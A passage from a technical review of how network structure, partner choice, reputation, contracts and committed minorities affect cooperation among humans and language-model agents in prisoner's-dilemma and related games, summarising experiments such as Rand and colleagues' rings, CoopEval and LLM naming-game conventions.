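The same people then played with neighbours who changed every round. Cooperation started at about the level where it had settled on the fixed networks.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also found that people who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated. People who had just defected responded only weakly to their neighbours, and if anything were less likely to cooperate when many of them had cooperated. The researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. The gap between cooperators' and defectors' earnings in the neighbourhood did not predict what people did next, even though the screen showed those earnings. The theory relies mainly on people copying neighbours who earn more, and this result suggests they may not.

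### How the human results fit together

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once the payoffs and numbers of neighbours are side by side:

| | People per network | Neighbours each | b/c or equivalent | Is b/c > k? | Cooperation on fixed networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rand and colleagues, laboratory** | About 8 | 2 | 6 | Yes | Stable |
| **Rand and colleagues, online** | About 24 | 2, 4 or 6 | 2, 4 or 6 | In 3 of 9 cases | Stable in those 3 |
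| **Suri and Watts** | 24 | 5 | 2.67 | No | Declined |
| **Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, lattice** | 625 | 4 | 5.67 | Yes | Declined |
| **Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, unequal network** | 604 | 3.1 on average | 5.67 | Yes | Declined |

Rand and colleagues calculated the equivalent ratios. The payoffs of 7, 10 and 0 do not divide into a fixed cost and a fixed benefit, so the researchers used a general formula, which gives (7 + 10)/(10 − 7), or 5.67.

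Suri and Watts's result is consistent with the rule. Their b/c was too low for cooperation on any of the networks, and people had the same number of neighbours in every network, so the rule gives no reason to expect a difference between them. They also showed people their neighbours' contributions but not their earnings, which made it hard to copy whoever was doing best. Several other experiments that found no benefit from networks did not meet the rule's condition. For example, *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) used the same payoffs as the 2012 experiment but gave each person eight neighbours.

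The 2012 experiment is harder to explain, because it satisfied the rule and cooperation still declined. Rand and colleagues point out that it had only one group on each network, so its 1,229 participants provide two independent observations. The participants were also high-school students, who may have experimented more, and frequent switching between cooperation and defection breaks up clusters of cooperators. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that cooperation would have held up with more groups or older players.

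Network size may matter as well. With 24 people and four neighbours each, the threshold is 5.5 under the exact formula for finite networks, so a b/c of 6 is only just above it. The best evidence that fixed networks stabilise human cooperation therefore comes from small rings where people have two neighbours. We can infer little from it about large networks or networks with hubs.

### Learning from one's own earnings

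Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, offer an explanation that involves no copying at all. In their simulations, each player cooperates with some probability p and adjusts it according to whether the last round was satisfying. A round is satisfying if the player's payoff r, averaged over its neighbours, is above an aspiration level A. The strength of the reaction is

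s = tanh[β(r − A)],

where β sets how sensitive players are to their payoffs. After a satisfying round of cooperation, p rises by (1 − p)s. After a disappointing one, s is negative and p falls by p|s|. Defection works the same way, so a satisfied defector becomes more likely to defect again and a disappointed one becomes more likely to cooperate. Players also make occasional mistakes.

In the main simulations, A = 1, β = 0.2 and p starts at 80%. Suppose a player cooperates and exactly one of its neighbours does too, with c = 1:

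| | Average payoff per neighbour | Player's chance of intending to cooperate next |
|---|---|---|
| **b = 6, two neighbours** | 2 | Rises to 84% |
| **b = 6, six neighbours** | 0 | Falls to 64% |
| **b = 2, two neighbours** | 0 | Falls to 64% |

In the top row, two neighbouring cooperators can keep each other satisfied, whatever their other neighbours do. A defector surrounded by defectors earns nothing, is disappointed and tries cooperating. Small clusters of cooperators can therefore form and last on a fixed ring. If players change places every round, a cooperator's neighbours are no more likely than anyone else to be cooperating. With b = 2, even a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate earns only 1, which just meets its aspiration, so nothing reinforces cooperation.

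Averaged over 1,000 simulations, cooperation was higher in fixed rings than in reshuffled ones when b/c was 6 and players had few neighbours. This advantage shrank as the number of neighbours grew, and when b/c was 2 it was small for any number of neighbours. When b/c was 6, the advantage appeared over a fairly wide range of aspiration levels.

This account matches Rand and colleagues' results and the failures at low b/c. The same kind of learning also produces moody conditional cooperation, which is hard to explain with copying models. It is less clear whether the account explains the decline in the 2012 experiment, because Ezaki and Masuda simulated only rings and only b/c ratios of 2 and 6. Still, it describes people better than copying does, because people in the 2012 experiment ignored differences in earnings.

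This is what Foster and colleagues call an intrinsic rule. An AI agent that adjusts its behaviour during a task might therefore respond to a network in the same way, even if its user never copies anyone else's set-up.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the ring

*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the ring experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now long out of date. The study used rings of 8 and 25 agents, with the same payoffs, numbers of neighbours and numbers of rounds as Rand and colleagues, and ran each condition five times.

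On the smaller ring, with two neighbours and b/c = 6, GPT-4 cooperated more when its neighbours changed every round than when they stayed the same, the opposite of what people did. GPT-3.5 tended to alternate between rounds of higher and lower cooperation. On the larger ring, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time, whatever the payoffs and number of neighbours.

On the larger ring, GPT-4 cooperated a lot when it had two neighbours, particularly when b/c was above 2, and much less when it had more neighbours and b/c did not exceed k. Han and colleagues conclude that the models were largely insensitive to b/c and k, but this describes GPT-3.5 better than GPT-4. Defectors earned significantly more than cooperators in both models' populations, even where b/c was greater than k. Clustering had nearly removed the reward for defecting among people, but GPT-4's high cooperation on sparse rings did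 not remove it.

The prompts repeated the instructions given to the human participants and told the model to emulate a human. Han and colleagues did this instead of telling the model to maximize profit because they wanted to know whether models could stand in for people in experiments. The results therefore show how two old models portrayed a human player. An agent working for a user would have different instructions, and the instructions can matter a great deal, as they did for Claude in the collective-risk game.

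### Open-weight models on the 2012 networks

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (June 2026) put language models on the lattice and the unequal network from the 2012 experiment, with the same payoffs, in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. Each agent saw its neighbours' last choices and their earnings per link. The researchers called the two actions "green" and "brown" in the prompts to make the models less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma.

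The researchers first ran nine open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families on the fixed lattice. Two were Llama models that other developers had modified to weaken their safety training. Cooperation varied widely between models. Qwen3 32B cooperated most, and the modified models behaved differently from the originals. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the remaining tests.

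The table gives the average share of rounds in which people and Llama 4 agents cooperated, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets:

| | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed lattice** | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| **Fixed unequal network** | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
| **Reshuffled lattice** | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| **Reshuffled unequal network** | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

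People cooperated about eight percentage points more on the fixed networks than on the reshuffled ones. This difference may not be due to fixed neighbours, because the fixed rounds include the start of the experiment, when people were new to the game and cooperation was high. Reshuffling had no consistent effect on Llama 4, lowering its cooperation by about five points on the lattice and raising it by about five on the unequal network.

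Llama 4's cooperation also fell early and then levelled off, much as people's did. This similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had picked Llama 4 for its resemblance to the human average on the fixed lattice.

The same average cooperation rate can come from very different behaviour. The average is 30% if 30% of agents always cooperate and the rest always defect, but also if every agent cooperates at random in 30% of rounds. Only the first population has agents that cooperate consistently and could form a stable cluster.

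On the fixed lattice, cooperation rates varied much more between people than between Llama 4 agents. The standard deviation was 17 points for people and 6.9 for Llama 4. If every agent had cooperated at random with a probability of 29% over 51 rounds, as many as people played, it would have been about 6.4 points, so chance could account for most of the variation between the agents. The differences between people were real, with some cooperating in most rounds and others almost never. The agents probably differed so little because they were all copies of one model with the same instructions. They varied more on the unequal network, perhaps because they had different numbers of neighbours.

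The models' decisions followed different rules from people's, though they were not random. Llama 4 often reacted more sharply than people to changes in how many neighbours had cooperated. On the fixed lattice, its chance of cooperating again after cooperating typically differed from people's by about 40 percentage points. After a defection, it responded to cooperating neighbours in the opposite way to people. These patterns held over 20 repeated runs.

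Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also replaced a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random. This brought the fluctuations on the fixed networks closer to the human data, but the agents' decision rules still differed from people's. A model that reproduces the human average could therefore respond quite differently from people if the payoffs or the network changed.

### Agents with assigned personalities

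In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) used prompts to assign each of fifty agents one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. Unlike the people on Rand and colleagues' rings, the agents could cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another. Personalities and strategies did not spread between agents.

Qiu compared a regular network, where each agent had four neighbours, with networks that had random shortcuts and one that had hubs. Over 20 rounds, cooperation was 48% on the regular network, 46% with few shortcuts, 37% with many and 42% with hubs. Qiu reported the same ranking with other random seeds and found that shortcuts also reduced cooperation in larger populations and with two other models.

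The difference in cooperation may be real, but tight local clusters cannot be the cause. Qiu's explanation is that neighbours on the regular network are often linked to each other, so cooperators there can support one another, while shortcuts expose them to distant defectors. In the paper's own measurements, however, neighbours are linked to each other less on the regular network than on any of the other three. It scores 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.34 for the network with few shortcuts.

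The hubs had a much larger effect. Cooperation across the network was 67.5% when the five best-connected agents had a warm, sociable personality, 44% when personalities were assigned at random, and 28% when those five had a commanding, goal-driven personality. Some of this difference follows from the set-up, since hubs take part in many of the games and their own moves count towards the total.

Other agents probably responded to the hubs too. When Qiu removed information about neighbours' past behaviour, cooperation fell from about 45% to 25%, whereas removing an agent's history with each partner made little difference. These agents seem to have followed their neighbours' general behaviour more than they reciprocated how each partner had treated them.

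### When strategies are copied

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026) comes closer to the process the theory describes. It simulated 50 GPT-4o agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma on various networks. Each agent's strategy was a prompt written in English, French or Hindi, and the simulation replicated and mutated these strategies over 100 generations.

Cooperation survived on every network and in every language, and was highest on networks with hubs. It fluctuated widely on stars and on networks where everyone was linked to everyone. Weak selection never favours cooperation on either of these structures in the one-shot donation game. On most other networks, agents that cooperated more also tended to do better. These results broadly agree with the theory, but the game was repeated, so agents could also protect themselves by retaliating. That may be why cooperation survived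 even on the unfavourable networks.

Language also affected the outcome. Strategies in Hindi drifted towards defection, those in French fluctuated most, and those in English kept a balance between types. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, likewise found that the language of the prompt changes how models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In an evolving population, such a difference can come from selection, from how GPT-4o interprets a strategy, or from how mutation changes strategies. If mutation in Hindi tends to make strategies harsher, for instance, defection could spread even if it earns nothing extra. Comparing these results with runs in which payoffs did not affect replication would separate these explanations.

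de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *Theory-Grounded LLM Societies for Emergent Coordination*, programmed the copying directly. Forty agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds, and each had a numerical tendency to cooperate. After every round, a formula moved this number towards those of better-paid neighbours, using the Fermi rule, and also adjusted it according to the agent's own payoffs. A language model only gave advice, which the formula took into account.

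Cooperation peaked at 80% in this system and at 55% in a version without the formula, where the language model alone decided how agents changed. When the researchers forced 15% of the agents to defect after 30 rounds, the full system recovered within eight rounds, while the other version did not react. But that version lacked both copying and learning from one's own payoffs, so the comparison cannot show which of the two made the difference. The results also come from agents with such a rule built in, so they give no evidence that language models would copy successful neighbours on their own.

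A different network did best in each of these simulations. De Curtò and de Zarzà found the most cooperation on networks with tight local groups and a few shortcuts, whereas hubs did best in the multilingual study and the regular network did best in Qiu's. The games, models and ways of changing behaviour all differed, so the results do not directly conflict, but none of the three rankings is a safe guide to laying out a network of deployed agents. In de Curtò and de Zarzà's simulations, where agents added up their earnings from all their neighbours, income was also much more unequal on the network with hubs, with a Gini coefficient (where 0 means equal incomes) of 0.42 compared with 0.24.

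## Leaving, choosing and rating partners

In most of the network experiments, people and agents either kept the neighbours they started with or got new ones at random. Many deployed agents have more choice over their partners. For example, a purchasing assistant can stop ordering from a supplier that cheats it, and may be able to look up how another supplier has treated its customers.

### How cutting links creates assortment

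If cooperators leave defectors but stay with each other, more and more of their partners will be cooperators. In *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak calculate when this is enough to save cooperation. In their model, any two agents can form a link, and links between a cooperator and a defector can break sooner than links between two cooperators. If links change much faster than behaviour does, the number of links of each kind settles.

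Suppose that 60% of all possible links between cooperators exist at any time, but only 20% of those between a cooperator and a defector. This happens if all links form at the same rate and the mixed ones break six times as fast. In a population of 100, with b = 3 and c = 1 for each link, agents earn approximately:

| Cooperators in the population | A cooperator's partners | Cooperator earns | A defector's cooperating partners | Defector earns |
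|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 6 cooperators, 18 defectors | −6 | 2 | 6 |
| **25** | 15 cooperators, 15 defectors | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| **50** | 30 cooperators, 10 defectors | 50 | 10 | 30 |

Cutting links has turned the dilemma into a convention with a tipping point at 25% cooperators. In general, let f_CC be the fraction of possible links between cooperators that exist, f_CD the fraction of possible mixed links, and a = 1 − f_CD/f_CC. Cooperation can survive if

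a > c/b,

and it takes over if the share of cooperators starts above (1 − a)c/[a(b − c)].

This condition resembles Hamilton's rule, but a also reflects how many partners agents have. Suppose 20% of the possible links between defectors exist too. When half the population cooperates, cooperators make up 75% of a cooperator's partners and 50% of a defector's. Assortment is 0.25, below the one third that Hamilton's rule requires, but cooperators still earn more in total because they have twice as many partners. Users who compared profit per transaction would see defectors ahead, at 1.5 against 1.25.

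Defectors can cancel the effect by replacing lost partners quickly. In the example, if defectors form links with cooperators more than about 2.7 times as fast as cooperators do with each other, f_CD rises above 40% and cooperation dies out from any starting point. If links between defectors and cooperators form faster than they break, f_CD is above one half. Cooperation then requires b to be more than twice c, even if links between cooperators never break. A defector that can easily return under a new identity has a similar advantage.

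Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2010) reached a similar conclusion in *Evolution of Cooperation on Stochastic Dynamical Networks*, which keeps the total number of links fixed. Whenever a link breaks, one of the two partners forms a new link with a random replacement. Cooperation did better the more easily links between cooperators and defectors broke compared with links between cooperators. It also did better when links between defectors broke easily, even though this freed defectors to look for cooperators. Wu and colleagues attribute this to some individuals ending up with more links than others.

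### How quickly agents need to change partners

These formulas assume that links change much faster than behaviour. In 2006 Francisco Santos, Jorge Pacheco and Tom Lenaerts simulated other speeds in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*. In the main simulations, b/c was 2 and each of the 1,000 agents started with 30 links. Half of the agents cooperated at first.

At each step, the simulation updated either a strategy or a link. In a strategy update, an agent compared its total payoff with a random neighbour's and copied that neighbour's strategy with a probability given by the Fermi rule. W is the number of link updates per strategy update.

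In a link update, any agent linked to a defector tried to leave, even if it was a defector itself. When only one of the two partners tried to leave, the one with the higher payoff was slightly more likely to decide whether the link was kept. An agent that earned 30 more than its partner decided 54% of the time. An agent that left a defector then linked to one of that defector's other partners. This is a sensible place to look for a cooperator, because defectors seek them out too.

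When links never changed, defectors took over. Once W exceeded about 4, cooperators eliminated the defectors. With this many links, the rule for fixed networks would require b/c above 30, so changing partners made cooperation possible at a far lower ratio. The threshold for W rose when payoffs had a stronger influence. It also rose when agents had more links, because there were more links to change.

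Deployed agents might easily meet this condition if users keep the same set-up for months while their assistants switch suppliers daily. But an agent that revises its own behaviour during a task may change its strategy as quickly as it changes partners.

### People who can change partners

In *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011) tested partner choice with 800 volunteers, according to The Harvard Crimson (2011). Groups averaged 20 people and started with a random 20% of possible links, so each person had about four neighbours. In each round, people either did nothing or gave up 50 points per neighbour so that each neighbour gained 100. They had to treat all their neighbours the same way.

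*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which people could change their links. After each round, the researchers picked 10% of all pairs in the slow condition and 30% in the fast condition. One member of each chosen pair learned what the other had just done, and could then break their link or form one if they had none. In a group of 20, each person made about one link decision per round in the slow condition and three in the fast one.

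Cooperation fell over time on fixed networks and in the slow condition but remained stable in the fast condition. The rule b/c > k predicts the decline on fixed networks, since b/c was 2 and people had about four neighbours. In the fast condition, people tended to break links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators. Jordan and colleagues suggest that people also cooperated to attract new partners, even when their current neighbours were defecting.

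Being able to move away isn't always enough to sustain cooperation. In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015), people could move around a grid instead of choosing partners directly, and this had no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds, as those at the edges stopped tolerating defectors.

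### A learned system that recommends links

A platform could also suggest partners. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues tested this in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), with groups of 16 people who played 15 rounds for real money. Cooperating cost a player 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. After each round, a system recommended links to make or break, and players could accept or refuse.

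Averaged over all four conditions, cooperation started at 69.5%. In the final round, it was:

| Recommendations | Groups | Final cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **None (fixed network)** | 11 | 42.8% |
| **Random changes to 30% of possible links** | 13 | 57.0% |
| **A rule that separates cooperators from defectors, then links cooperators** | 11 | 61.2% |
| **A learned system** | 13 | 77.7% |

The learned system was a neural network trained by trial and error on simulated players, which McKee and colleagues had fitted to the behaviour of people in the other conditions. The system almost always recommended adding links between cooperators and removing links between defectors. Early in the game, it often suggested linking defectors to cooperators, but later it increasingly recommended breaking such links.

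As a result, cooperators formed a densely connected core, while defectors tended to be at the edge with a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators. Assortment was close to zero, and defectors earned at least as much as cooperators on average throughout the game. People still became more cooperative, and McKee and colleagues suggest that a preference for fairness or a wish to conform may have influenced them.

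Follow-up experiments support this account of how the system worked. A simple set of probabilities that imitated the system's advice worked equally well with 14 new groups. In other groups, cooperation fell when the researchers matched the system's number of links without regard to who cooperated, and also when they linked as many people as possible.

Surrounding defectors with cooperators could backfire in a market of AI agents. The policy depends on defectors becoming more cooperative when their neighbours cooperate, even though defecting pays better. If users instead copy the most profitable set-ups, the policy would help defection spread. The rule that separates cooperators from defectors did less for cooperation among people, but it gradually removed the defectors' payoff advantage, so it may be safer where selection is strong.

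### Language models that rewire their network

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026), Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues gave language models the same payoffs and let them choose partners. They first presented the study at a workshop in October 2025 and published it in September 2026. They used small, older models (Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi 3). Each game had only eight agents and lasted 16 rounds. After each round, agents could keep or drop a randomly chosen neighbour, or add a randomly chosen stranger.

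When all eight agents ran on the same model, cooperation depended mostly on which model it was. The researchers started the games from three types of network:

| | Small-world network | Network with hubs | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Llama 3** | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| **Gemma 3** | 19% | 47% | 76% |
| **Phi 3** | 32% | 40% | 43% |

Fardnia and colleagues conclude that random structure increases cooperation, but the number of links could explain the difference. In the games that mixed all four models, agents started with an average of 6.25 neighbours out of a possible seven on the small-world network, but only 2.5 on the random network. Agents with fewer neighbours give up less by cooperating, and theory also predicts that cooperation survives more easily among them.

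Cooperative models tended to gain links over time, while Gemma 3's networks tended to lose them. This fits the idea that cooperation attracts partners, but the study had no condition with fixed links, so it can't show that choosing partners increased cooperation. Instructions also affected how often agents cooperated, from 65% of the time under a neutral prompt to 89% when told to maximise their own wealth and 93% when told to maximise society's.

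### Reciprocity and reputation

Instead of leaving a defector, an agent can stay and stop helping it. This can make cooperation worthwhile if the chance of another round with the same partner is above c/b (see the first section).

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice need another way to respond to defectors. Under indirect reciprocity, they help strangers who have helped others. In the simplest version, called image scoring, an agent's score goes up when it helps and down when it refuses, and others refuse to help agents with low scores. Suppose an agent knows a stranger's score with probability q and helps if it doesn't know. A cooperator earns b − c on average, while a defector earns (1 − q)b, so cooperation does better if

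qb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, agents must know the records of more than a third of the strangers they meet. This gets harder as the population grows, unless a platform publishes the records.

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) explains a flaw in image scoring. When no defectors are around, helping everyone works as well as refusing to help defectors. If agents that help everyone become common, defectors can return and exploit them. Agents that refuse to help a defector also damage their own score. More sophisticated rules fix this by treating such a refusal as justified, so the refuser keeps its good reputation. To apply such a rule, an agent must know what its partner did and what kind of agent the partner did it to.

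### The donor game with older models

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language models would develop such rules on their own. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all now superseded. Each run had 12 agents, all using the same model. Each agent started with 10 units and played 12 rounds. In every round, the researchers paired the agents, and one agent in each pair could give up any share of its units so that the other received twice that amount. Agents alternated between giving and receiving and never met the same partner twice.

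Donors saw what share the recipient had given in its previous turn as donor, what share the partner it gave to had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back. Each agent wrote its strategy in one sentence before the game. The richer half of each generation then survived and advised the newcomers. Each model had five runs of ten generations.

Claude's agents became much more generous in three of the five runs. In those runs, first-generation agents gave an average of 50% to 54% of their units, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a tipping point, though five runs are too few to establish one. GPT-4o's agents gave less over the generations in all five runs. Gemini's results varied, and in several runs cooperation grew and then collapsed.

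The strategies had also diverged by the tenth generation. One Claude agent opened with a donation of 62% and had a detailed formula for cutting donations to ungenerous partners, while one GPT-4o agent opened with 6%. Part of this difference may come from how the models revised the advice, because Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while GPT-4o's were often less generous.

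Information about earlier partners seems to have helped. When donors saw only one step back, cooperation increased less among Claude's agents, and Gemini's small gains disappeared. In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's agents did better with this option but used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

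### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared reciprocity and reputation with two other ways of supporting cooperation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and the small Qwen3-30B. They prompted each model to maximise its own points.

The models played four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma, with b = 2 and c = 1.
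- A public goods game with three players and m = 1.5.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers earn that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2 and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.
- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

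The researchers ran each game once without any mechanism, and then with each of four. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and they saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, and players saw their new partner's recent record. One version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners.

Under mediation, players could let a mediator choose for them. A mediator might cooperate for everyone if all players delegate to it, but defect for those who delegate if anyone refuses. Under contracts, players could agree to transfer points depending on what each of them does. In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract might make a defector give a cooperating partner 2 points, so that exploiting a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

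In theory, each mechanism can make cooperation the best choice for selfish players, but everyone defecting also remains stable. The table shows the models' average payoff on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The figures for individual games are rescaled from the published payoffs.

| | None | Repetition | Reputation, partner's record only | Reputation, earlier partners too | Mediation | Contracts |
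|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 10% | 77% | 41% | 36% | 83% | 84% |
| **Public goods** | 3% | 33% | 17% | 10% | 47% | 88% |
| **Traveller's dilemma** | 6% | 36% | 4% | 2% | 67% | 71% |
| **Trust game** | 9% | 89% | 67% | 43% | 81% | 78% |
| **Average** | 7% | 59% | 32% | 23% | 70% | 80% |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, about half the time in most of the games. Models that cooperate readily in longer games may therefore not cooperate in a single encounter.

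### Why cooperation fell when partners changed

Repeated play with the same partner supported cooperation well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, but cooperation fell sharply in all four games when partners changed each round. Even when the models could see their partners' records, they cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned uncertainty about what others would do in 58% of their decisions.

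Other results also contradict the theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, when models saw only their partner's own record, their average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, even though a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. Information about earlier partners lowered cooperation in every game, when it should have helped agents recognise justified refusals. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may handle long histories badly.

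More information had the opposite effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the donor game. This may be because those agents all ran on one model and inherited advice from earlier generations, so they probably judged one another in similar ways. In *CoopEval*, different models had to interpret the records independently. If one agent sees a refusal as justified and another sees it as defection, cooperation can break down even if neither wants to exploit anyone. A marketplace might therefore need to publish a shared rule for judging behaviour as well as a record of it, though *CoopEval* didn't test such a rule.

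### Mediators, contracts and selection

Mediation and contracts did better on average partly because the group often needed only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. Contracts beat mediation mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the mediator the group had chosen.

Contracts can also divide the gains unequally. In the public goods game, Claude earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Both averages are uncertain because each match-up ran only three times. Contracts require enforceable payments, and mediation requires a third party that everyone trusts.

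High cooperation scores aren't always good for people. In the traveller's dilemma, full cooperation means that both sellers charge the highest price, and mediation and contracts brought the models most of the way to full cooperation.

Tewolde and colleagues then applied the replicator equation to a population that started with equal shares of the six models. Without a mechanism, selection lowered the average score from 7% to 2%. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection raised it to between 99% and 100%, because the models that handled the mechanism badly died out. They couldn't run this test for reputation because its payoffs don't come from fixed match-ups.

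This is encouraging, because selection usually erodes cooperation in these games. However, the selection was only among six general-purpose models. In an open population, somebody could add an agent designed to exploit the mechanism, and Tewolde and colleagues leave that case to future work.

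## Committed minorities, liars and the tipping of norms

A committed defector is an agent that always defects, whatever its payoff. Somebody who adds one to disrupt a market may not care whether it earns anything. Partner choice, retaliation and contracts can all lower a defector's earnings. Low earnings eventually remove an ordinary defector, because its user switches to something better, but a committed defector's owner keeps it running at a loss. Other agents continue to meet it, and some may copy it.

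### How committed agents affect selection

Researchers call committed players zealots and have mostly studied ones that always cooperate. Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, analysed them in a large well-mixed population. As in the grid simulations, a defector earns T from a cooperator and two cooperators earn 1 each. Let y be the number of committed cooperators per ordinary agent, and let w, between 0 and 1, be the strength of selection. Every ordinary agent ends up cooperating if

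T ≤ 1 + y/w.

With five committed cooperators per 100 ordinary agents, this holds for T up to 1.5 when w is 0.1, but only up to 1.05 when w is 1. Defecting still earns more than cooperating, but under weak selection agents often copy behaviour that earns less, and the committed cooperators are always there to be copied.

Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, give the equations for the Fermi rule. Swapping the roles in them shows what committed defectors do where population structure favours cooperation. Suppose assortment lets cooperators earn 0.5 more than defectors, as it does when b = 3, c = 1 and r = 0.5, and agents can copy anyone. With z committed defectors per ordinary agent, the share of ordinary agents that cooperate settles at

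1 − z/(e^(0.5β) − 1),

or at zero if this is negative.

| Committed defectors per 100 ordinary agents | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 80% | 98% | Over 99% |
| **5** | 2% | 92% | 99% |
| **10** | 0% | 85% | 98% |

Strong selection protects cooperation here, because agents rarely copy a behaviour that earns less. Users who watch results closely therefore defend cooperation against committed defectors, provided that cooperation earns more.

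In a finite population, the committed side always wins in the end if ordinary agents only copy. *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* (2013) makes this point about a single committed cooperator, and it applies equally to a single committed defector. Once every ordinary agent defects, there is no cooperator left to copy. The time this takes matters most, and it depends strongly on β. With 20 ordinary agents, one committed defector and the same payoff advantage for cooperators, it takes an average of about 80 comparisons per agent at β = 0.1, but about 14,000 at β = 1.

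Network structure can change how much committed agents increase cooperation. Cardillo and Masuda simulated a prisoner's dilemma on networks of 1,000 agents with six neighbours on average, and placed committed cooperators at random. Cooperation among the other agents rose clearly once more than a quarter of the population was committed on a network with hubs, but not on networks where agents had similar numbers of neighbours. Like other benefits of hubs, this increase depended on agents comparing total payoffs instead of average payoffs.

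### Persistent defectors among language models

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) put persistent defectors into a population of 104 language-model agents. By default, five agents had instructions to hold an extreme position whatever happened. In a five-round prisoner's dilemma, that position was to defect, and cooperation fell from 95% to 83% of all moves with GPT-5.5 and from 78% to 65% with GLM-4.7.

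The five agents' own moves explain only four or five points of each drop. The other GPT-5.5 agents must have cooperated in about 87% of their moves, compared with 95% before. Retaliation against the five would explain part of this decline. If agents met at random and stopped helping the five after the first round, they would still have cooperated about 92% of the time. The gap between 92% and 87% suggests that some agents also became less cooperative towards each other, but it is small for an experiment with three runs per condition.

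In other scenarios, the agents discussed a topic and gave their views on seven-point scales. During a simulated financial crisis, average answers moved about 2.8 points towards the extreme position, whether the population contained one, five or ten extremists. Chen and colleagues measured this shift from a survey taken before any discussion, so the result does not show that a single agent swayed a hundred others. Talking about a crisis might have produced the same shift without an extremist.

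Their comparison of network positions avoids this problem. In a simulated epidemic, if agents kept passing messages on indefinitely, it made no difference whether the extremists were the best-connected agents or random ones. If agents stopped after a while, the average shift was 3.66 points with well-connected extremists and 3.15 with random ones. A central position probably matters most when a message would otherwise die out before reaching everyone.

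### How a minority overturns a convention

The best-known experiments on committed minorities of language models concern conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) used the naming game, a standard model of how groups come to agree on a word. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents saw the results of their last five encounters but were not told that they belonged to a population.

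Groups of 24 agents still settled on a single letter with all four models tested. A simpler version with two letters, Q and M, shows how. Llama 3.1 almost always kept its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. A letter that happened to be slightly more common therefore produced more matches and spread.

All 40 runs with Llama 3.1 agents ended on M, even though agents with no history chose Q and M about equally often. The bias toward M came from how the model reacted to mixed histories. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

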